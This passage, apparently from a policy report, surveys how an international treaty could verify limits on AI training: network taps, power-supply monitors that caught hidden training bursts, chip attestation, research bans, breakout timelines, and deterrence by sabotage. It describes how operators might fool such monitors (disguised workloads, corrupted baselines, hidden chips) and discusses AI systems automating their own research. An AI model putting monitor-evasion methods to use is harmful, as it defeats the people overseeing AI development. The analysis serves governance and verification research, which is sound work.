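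Network taps could provide some of the evidence. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site. Tapping the cables between the chips inside would be harder because they carry far more data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record traffic without a processor that both governments have to trust. The recording is only raw evidence, so inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the operator used the chips legally.

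Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also drafted a complete verification system for rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Engineers could in principle add the equipment to existing data centres with parts already on sale. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody wired the devices incorrectly or tampered with them.

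Two companies have begun to build such equipment. Amodo is testing network taps and repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the site has only sixteen chips, nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000, and the equipment cannot detect undeclared chips. The company says the equipment is not ready for use in a treaty.

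### Listening to the power supply

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, though from a single chip. In November 2026, Kimpson attached a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a monitor only on permitted work, which meant running a finished model or sitting idle, and had it raise an alarm when the current no longer fitted that pattern. He then hid bursts of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among the permitted tasks. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

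Unlike teaching a monitor to recognise forbidden training, this approach does not require inspectors to foresee every disguise. Kimpson reports that monitors taught to recognise training in two earlier trials in 2026 were 97% and 98% accurate overall. In the second trial, detection fell to 43% against one disguise that the monitor had not learned.

Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave something out by mistake, the monitor raises alarms almost continuously, so they know something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss forbidden training. Inspectors can run a known training job to see whether the alarm works, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every kind of corruption. His model was also tiny by commercial standards, and he did not test the monitor against an operator that adjusted its disguises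 to evade detection.

False alarms would be a problem in a large data centre. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors might investigate only when many chips raised alarms together, as chips on a big training run probably would. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large cluster.

### Chips that report on themselves

An AI chip could report its own activity. Nvidia already builds a secret key into its H100 chip, which can use the key to sign a statement about the software it is running. This is called attestation, and cloud customers use it to check that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. A treaty version might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the code or data.

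In principle, this would be the best answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem, since inspectors would learn little beyond whether the operator had complied. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a "substantial but narrowing" gap between the commercial version and one that could resist a government with physical possession of the chip. A related proposal would let a training run start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys, but nobody has built a prototype.

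Trust is another obstacle. China would have to believe that American chips had no back door, and the United States would have to believe reports from chips in Chinese buildings. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem and warn that insecure chips might have to be replaced. Sensors and network taps avoid some of these problems because the two governments could examine them together and attach them to existing chips.

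### A pause before the tools are ready

In 2025 the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected the technical methods to remain possible to defeat until researchers made substantial progress. The trials of 2026 are part of that progress, but they covered one chip or one rack, which is far smaller than a national system.

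Governments may not have to wait for better verification tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available. Inspectors can see whether a site has power without learning anything about its software, so a shutdown would expose fewer secrets than any arrangement that kept the chips running. But few governments would accept the cost without a very serious scare.

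A middle course would let chips run approved models but not do any training. This would be easier to check than a limit on training, because inspectors could compare a sample of a model's answers with an approved copy's. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers research on this approach useful but warns researchers against devoting nearly all their effort to it. Checking the training itself is technically harder but would let some of it continue, as the draft treaty does. Under a ban on training, inspectors who only sampled answers might also miss that approved models were helping researchers find better methods, unless they checked what the models were working on.

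### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can move two sides further from a treaty as well as closer to one. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Neither country has to stop developing AI, but each gets warning of what the other is doing.

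Suppose China fears the records will reveal more than whether it has complied. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the timing of breakdowns might show how reliable the country's computing is. Analysts could combine these records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data, and keep them until a better AI could extract more. China therefore restricts what it provides. American officials are then less sure that it is complying, and American opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand closer inspections. Such inspections make China more worried about spying. The same can happen with the roles reversed.

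Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at inferring other things from the same data. Each government has to consider the most its rival might learn, so the range of agreements both would accept may shrink as monitoring improves.

Daley's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how strong the effect is, and nuclear history partly counts against it. Baker notes that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more important long-range ones, and that the IAEA moved from inspecting research reactors to covering all of a country's nuclear facilities. In those cases, experience with limited inspections seems to have made stricter ones easier to accept. However, the superpowers accepted these inspections as the Cold War was ending, and watching missiles leave a factory exposes less than watching a laboratory's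 experiments.

The cycle would probably also be weaker under a complete halt than under the agreement Daley considers, because laboratories that have stopped training have fewer new experiments to hide. They would still want to protect their existing models and methods. His warning applies most strongly to pacing agreements and to bans with many permitted uses.

### Daley's remedies

Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, is to build systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. These would replace the promise inspectors often make to ignore anything irrelevant they see. Testers would measure how much other information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but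 nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a hostile government. Intelligence agencies would still draw conclusions from other sources.

He would also have a panel that both governments trust test the ways of cheating that critics worry about before an agreement comes up for approval. The panel would publish how likely inspectors were to catch each one but keep the details secret. Other teams would repeat the tests, and everyone would disclose who paid them. Supporters would have to admit real weaknesses, and opponents would find it harder to claim that any imaginable trick makes a treaty worthless, as some did with underground cavities in the 1960s.

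American and Chinese engineers could do some of this testing together before their governments settle on fixed positions, as the seismologists did. Daley thinks two decades would be too long for AI, so he recommends short rounds of work that countries or unofficial groups could start separately. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss the possibilities. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to turn general promises into claims that inspectors can check, and calls for more research and testing that both countries can trust. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

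Daley wants evidence to arrive during training, along with a quick way to demand an inspection, because evidence that arrives after a finished model has been copied is too late. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. They observe that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. Automatic triggers would avoid this problem, but only if false alarms were rare.

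After a trigger, the parties must still judge what the evidence means, and they may do this better in private. Drawing on the collapse of the 1987 missile treaty, Mayhew and colleagues advise governments to take their suspicions to a joint commission early and, where possible, confidentially, because positions tend to harden once accusations are public. Under an AI treaty, alarms could start an inspection automatically, and the parties could then discuss the findings in confidence before deciding whether to accuse anyone.

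Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system, as long as governments give it the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Without that authority, gaps can last a long time. After 1963 the superpowers moved their tests underground, and diplomats took another 33 years to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

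## Restricting research and knowledge

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to restrict research as well as chips, because better methods would otherwise keep improving AI on the chips that inspectors monitor. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and this part of their plan interferes most with what people may study and publish.

### Why limits on chips may not be enough

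The drafters worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which the treaty's agency could answer by lowering its limits. Their example of a jump is the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Epoch AI compared 103 models that used it with 127 that did not, and estimated that it cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

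The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* show that the saving can grow with the size of the training run. The LSTM, an older design, needed about eight times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating from these results gives a saving of about 77-fold at the scale of notable models in 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of those in 2023. An invention like this helps a company with a large data centre far more than it helps someone hiding a few chips.

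The drafters also worry that an approach quite different from today's neural networks might need very little computing power. They point out that people learn from much less data than current AI does, so far more efficient methods are probably possible. This is their most speculative reason, since no such approach yet rivals the leading models. But if one succeeded, limits on chips would do little to stop it.

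New ideas can come from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in the open model families Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, half the number the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 running at 40% of full speed could repeat all the training in their paper in about 28 hours.

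Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, counted only the experiments that inventors published. He left out their failures and most of the later work showing whether an idea still helped in large models. The computing power used to develop a typical improvement is also growing. If the trend continues, by 2028 half of new improvements will need about 1,000 H100s or more.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by contrast, suggests that limits on computing may slow the improvement in methods substantially if the most valuable methods show their advantage only in large training runs. Researchers without many chips would then struggle to recognise them. The two findings are compatible, because a small laboratory can have a good idea but may be unable to tell it from the many that fail at scale. Chip limits alone would therefore probably slow research a good deal without stopping it.

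### What the drafters would forbid

The draft treaty would restrict research that could significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing needed to build it. It would also restrict research on better AI chips, on how to make them, and on training a model across many scattered sites, which would help people avoid inspectors. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and specialised robots, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

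An international office would sort the restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each country would set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental forbidden discoveries. The drafters suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

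The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes much further. It restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or efficient, even if the gain is small. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, however weak. The agency would be able to track where some researchers are as well as where they work.

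Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They base the smaller number partly on a remark by the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues conclude that the group that matters numbers in the thousands or tens of thousands. But that estimate covers only people who can advance the frontier now, and a government with a secret project could use published work to train more.

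Governments could also pay AI engineers to do other work. From 1994 an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. AI engineers would cost far more, but paying 5,000 of them $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

### Checking on researchers

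In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, examines how governments could tell whether others were obeying such a ban. He starts from the draft treaty and leaves open exactly which research it would forbid. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and independent researchers with few resources. For checks on how people use chips, he assumes that governments have already found and begun to monitor the vast majority of chips.

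Scher lists 28 measures in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, without numerical scores. Five of the measures, such as teaching researchers the rules, would give other governments more confidence even though they are not verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Measures | Ranked first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
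| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | AI systems that review code | Inspectors must know that the reviewer sees all the code and cannot be fooled |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | It misses training on hidden chips |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably show what a model is unable to do |

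Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Other measures have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. Polygraph tests rank near the bottom because scientists have not established that they work for screening.

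Reviewing training runs looks especially useful. A secret team might invent a method on a few hidden chips and then want a large data centre to exploit it. If inspectors checked all the code for big training runs there, they could refuse any run that used an unfamiliar method. Software could do most of the checking and show a human only the suspicious cases, which would protect commercial secrets.

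Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving in computing would take about 42 years instead of about four. That would greatly improve the treaty's prospects, although progress might slow less than this if the remaining researchers concentrated on the best ideas.

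He is uncertain how well the whole system would work. Many of the measures need more development, and some may prove undesirable. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because violators could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones.

### How nuclear secrecy worked

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before governments did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of American law, recounts that Leo Szilard and others began withholding important papers in 1940 for fear of helping Nazi Germany. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Keeping this one small result secret may therefore have held back the German programme.

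The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote this kind of secrecy into United States law. Information about making or using atomic weapons, or producing the material for them, became "restricted data" as soon as it existed, even if a private citizen worked it out without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, and officials have since declassified a good deal of the information.

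The most important nuclear secrets did not stay secret for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 closely copied it. By 1968 four more countries had tested hydrogen bombs, although the United States had never published how to make one. Between 1964 and 1967 an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design.

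In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule on born secrets is constitutional.

These failures did less harm than they might have, because nobody can build a bomb from a design alone. Libya bought a design and centrifuge parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had made no bomb material when it gave up its programme in 2003. Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, but control of the material probably did more to keep the number of nuclear states low.

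AI secrets would have to do more of the work, because each leaked training method would weaken the control of chips as well.

### Knowledge that is already out, and machines that produce more

The nuclear physics needed for the first bombs was also public before the war, but governments built the weapons themselves and could keep much of the engineering secret from the start. Private companies did the engineering for AI, and many published it. No treaty can withdraw the papers and programs that people have already downloaded. Governments could still protect the leading companies' unpublished methods, though Scher warns that these methods are often small pieces of knowledge that an employee can easily take to another employer.

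AI systems that do research are a greater problem, because they weaken the argument that only a few thousand people need watching. A company or government could run as many copies of such a system as its chips allowed. Scher notes that once AI can do this work alone, a secret project will need only computing power. Small models that run on consumer hardware would be particularly hard to find.

Automating research would help inspectors in one way, because monitoring a machine closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist. In monitored data centres, software could screen what AI systems were working on, or chips could run only models from an approved list. But users might disguise forbidden research as permitted work, and neither method would affect hidden chips.

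Scher would prefer to keep AI from becoming good at research. For example, a rule could limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. This approach would have been more useful a few years ago, because companies already have models that speed up their own research. Scher also doubts that company security could stop a well-equipped state from stealing these models. A ban that began now would have to control how people use existing models as well as prevent better ones.

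### Freedom, safety research and unclear boundaries

American courts would be a serious obstacle to a ban on publishing research. Mark and Scher think that the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which only a machine can use. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to what nuclear weapons had already done, but no AI disaster has yet provided comparable evidence. A treaty cannot override the Constitution. Congress could probably defend a licence for large experiments more easily than a ban on papers, and Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of licensing models.

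Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. But they left most of the field open, while the treaty would close the main line of research in AI. Scher also warns that governments could use the treaty's enforcement tools for political repression. This risk is small for whistleblower rewards and much larger for monitoring software on researchers' computers, especially in countries without independent courts.

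A ban might also obstruct the safety research that is supposed to make it temporary. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, but a strict official might have forbidden it because it also made chatbots far more useful. Supporters can reply that researchers have plenty to study in existing models and that the treaty permits exceptions for safety tests. This reply works well for research on understanding and testing current models, but less well for new training methods, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. Research on such methods would need to go in the controlled category, with quick decisions and a way to appeal them.

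The boundary is hard to draw because nobody can foresee everything an idea will lead to. The Transformer's inventors were working mainly on machine translation, the kind of specific application the draft treaty encourages. Under the draft treaty, officials would answer researchers' questions and revise the rules, and Scher suggests that high-risk laboratories register their plans in advance. Both measures would prevent some accidental violations, but in 2017 an official reading a plan to improve translation would probably have approved it.

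Governments could avoid many of these disputes by regulating which methods people use on monitored chips instead of which ideas they study. Scher and colleagues already want inspectors to allow medium-sized training runs only if they use approved methods. Under a rule limited to methods, theorists and people with a few chips could keep working and publishing, while most new methods would stay out of the large data centres where they are most useful. But people with hidden chips could also use the published ideas, so governments that doubt their ability to find secret data centres would have more reason to want the wider ban on research.

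## Stopping violators

Inspectors and informants can expose a violation, but other governments still have to stop the violator before it finishes the forbidden system. Their options depend mostly on how much time they have.

### Detection and breakout

Breakout time starts when a violator breaks the rules, openly or secretly. Before it runs out, other governments have to notice the violation, agree on what it means and intervene. If breakout takes 60 days and detection takes 20, they have 40 days left to agree and intervene.

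Breakout can be quick for nuclear weapons too, since the IAEA estimates that plutonium metal can be turned into bomb parts in seven to ten days. But a country with one bomb still has to build an arsenal and the missiles to carry it. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and did not test a missile that could reach the American mainland until 2017, so its adversaries had eleven years to bargain, apply sanctions and improve their defences. A superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as one copy worked. Its owner could also send the weights to other sites within hours, and the model would then survive an air strike that destroyed the chips it ran on.

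Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, so nobody can calculate the breakout time for one. The table shows how long a government that expelled inspectors would need to complete training runs of three sizes if its chips ran at 40% of full speed. The largest actual runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025.

| H100s seized | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
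|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A real project would take longer, because its researchers would also have to run experiments and recover from failures. The draft treaty's low limit also gives other governments some warning. A violator with 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in seven hours, but if it needed 10²⁷, it would take more than nine months longer. Better methods would shorten that time, to about three months if they cut the computing needed by a factor of three.

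Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty may leave too little time to stop a violator, because it keeps existing chips and factories instead of destroying them. They concede that this may not be the best balance, and rely on good monitoring and a firm will to enforce the rules. Their choice makes force more likely. Governments could try sanctions and negotiation if a violator had to rebuild its chip supply first, but if they had only a few weeks, sabotage or an attack might be the only responses quick enough.

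One possible compromise is to let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, as the treaty version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would do. The limits are meant to separate permitted use from forbidden training. They would probably also lengthen breakout time, because a violator would have to install new networking equipment before a large training run.

### The ladder of responses

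Under the draft, a member that suspects another must notify both the suspect and the treaty's council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council is not satisfied, it can order an inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone leaving. Even if the council decides at once, six days could pass before inspectors enter the building. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the legal limit.

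These exchanges are most useful when the violation is a mistake, or when a company has broken the rules without its government's knowledge. The government can then shut down the project and prosecute the people responsible. If the government itself is the violator, the council can demand that it accept closer monitoring or surrender chips, and can call for sanctions.

Sanctions usually take years to work. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran in December 2006, and Iran did not agree to lasting limits on its nuclear programme until July 2015. Sanctions may deter a government that is still deciding whether to cheat, but a leader who expects superintelligence to make the country rich and safe within months has little reason to give in.

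Export controls on chips can keep a country from becoming a threat. The website's version would also bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members without the agency's approval. But a country that already has enough chips can use them until they wear out.

The draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, members should first try milder steps, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

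Sabotage is faster than sanctions but rarely decisive. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. A worm that damaged chips would have to work on several makes of hardware, and operators could switch off the power before it spread far.

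Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, and a missile strike could destroy one in minutes. The draft treaty requires the attacker to limit harm to civilians, announce what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone. The attacker may not seize territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. These rules might prevent some abuses, but a government whose data centre has just been bombed may retaliate anyway.

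### States that never signed

The draft permits the same measures against countries outside the treaty. The website's version would also give only members access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, so a non-member could lose access without having tried to build superintelligence. A departing member would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines, and remain open to attack if it later pursued superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a country keep what it built as a member.

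Enforcing the ban by force is hard to defend under international law. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and the United Nations Charter forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter and argue that superintelligence could arrive too fast for a state to wait.

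Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike first, and those who would allow it usually require that an attack be imminent. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and the country doing it may intend no harm. Treaty members can promise not to call each other's strikes aggression, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that made no such promise. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

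The Security Council could remove much of the difficulty by declaring unauthorised work on superintelligence a threat to peace. Its decisions bind all UN members, including those that reject the treaty. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions on it even though it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution on AI would give sanctions, and possibly force, a much sounder legal basis than Article 51 does. But Russia, Britain or France could veto it, even if the United States and China agreed.

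### North Korea, Iraq and Iran

In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium did not match the samples inspectors had taken. Using intelligence from member states, the agency asked to see two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. The American government considered bombing the country's reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. The Americans negotiated a freeze instead, which lasted eight years. The deal broke down in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Perry World House sees no sign that North Korea wants to slow its work on nuclear missiles and other delivery systems.

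Inspectors caught North Korea cheating fourteen years before its first nuclear test. The response failed because the country could threaten South Korea with conventional weapons and its leaders were willing to endure sanctions. A violator of an AI treaty might be able to retaliate in similar ways, and would need to hold out for only months.

Bombing can miss secret facilities, as it did in Iraq. After Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. American aircraft missed much of it in the 1991 Gulf War because planners did not know where it was. Inspectors who entered the country after its defeat found the remaining facilities and dismantled them. When Iraq obstructed later inspections, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years.

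Without weapons inspectors in the country, foreign governments knew much less about what Iraq was doing. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly because they wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. An AI treaty could lead to the same mistake, because governments would again have to judge a hidden programme from incomplete intelligence.

Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran gradually expanded its enrichment. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026), enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined nine days later.

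The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). But Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not said what happened to the uranium. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

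A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting, its inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Perry World House concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far.

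The attacks probably made it much harder for Iran to enrich more uranium, but they also caused the IAEA to lose track of the uranium Iran already had. Similarly, a strike on a data centre could destroy the chips but lead the host country to expel inspectors and leave copies of the model in unknown places. The best time to strike would be before training had produced anything worth copying, but the evidence of a violation would be weakest then.

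### Enforcing a ban on the great powers

These three countries were much weaker than the countries that punished them. An AI treaty would also have to restrain the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and vetoes in the UN Security Council. The two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could not rule against either country.

The website's version has a larger council, with seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. The council decides most matters by majority and no member has a veto, so it could find the United States or China in violation. Enforcing that finding would be harder. Both versions let a member use force on credible evidence, subject to later review, but an American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

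Great powers usually respond to each other's violations by giving up their own restraint. The United States did this when it left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. Under an AI ban, the threat to resume training might deter a government that prefers a mutual halt to a race. It would be less likely to deter one that expected to finish building the banned AI before its rival could catch up.

Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large groups of chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would let others stop a great power without attacking its territory. But each government would have to trust its rival not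 to shut down its computers during an unrelated dispute, and a country holding its own chips might bypass the controls. Such arrangements still seem more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers are already approaching a balance, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each can hold back the others without a treaty. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every government can foresee this, none should try.

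*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that countries would want to stop a rival's superintelligence project. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons good enough to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and if it lost control of the system, they would be in danger too. No promise of peaceful use would reassure them. They could stop the project because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, a fragile supply of chips and companies with weak security. They might begin by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles.

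*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as the most important activity to deter. To make deterrence more stable, it recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. It also advises against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

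The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival finishes its system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that deterrence does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a government may hold back if it expects sabotage from anyone. They hope MAIM will work for some years, until states can build something more stable.

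In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) gets the nuclear lesson backwards. The Cold War superpowers avoided war, he says, because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is a policy of striking first. He is right about the difference, but it doesn't prove that sabotage cannot deter anyone.

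### Unclear limits and poor visibility

Peter Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and that governments can see an attack coming. AI research has no equally clear line. MIRI warns that a developer could automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify attacking it. A model built to write better software may also become better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that.

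Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

The cyberattack comparison is not very convincing, because a laboratory's use of AI in research is less obvious than a national blackout. Leading companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so governments would have to decide how much automation was too much. The estimate that recursion would take months or years supports the argument better, but MIRI points out that others consider a much faster recursion plausible.

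Governments might also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. The United States might also miss a better method that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. If both governments feared missing a breakthrough, each might attack early because it expected the other to do so. Spies monitoring a rival's project could also steal methods that speed up their own country's work.

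Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They argue that threats of sabotage could help by persuading rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish an activity it needs inspections to detect. The government could threaten something else the rival values, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

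### Whether sabotage can stop a determined rival

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. In exercises where players acted as American and Chinese officials, the two sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both down, but MIRI's analyst had not seen even missile strikes stop development. The evidence is limited because players' choices and the organisers' rules determined the results, but it fits what happened with Stuxnet.

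Mazarr and two RAND colleagues say that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A country that finished a superintelligence in time might also use it to block the attack. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near paranoia.

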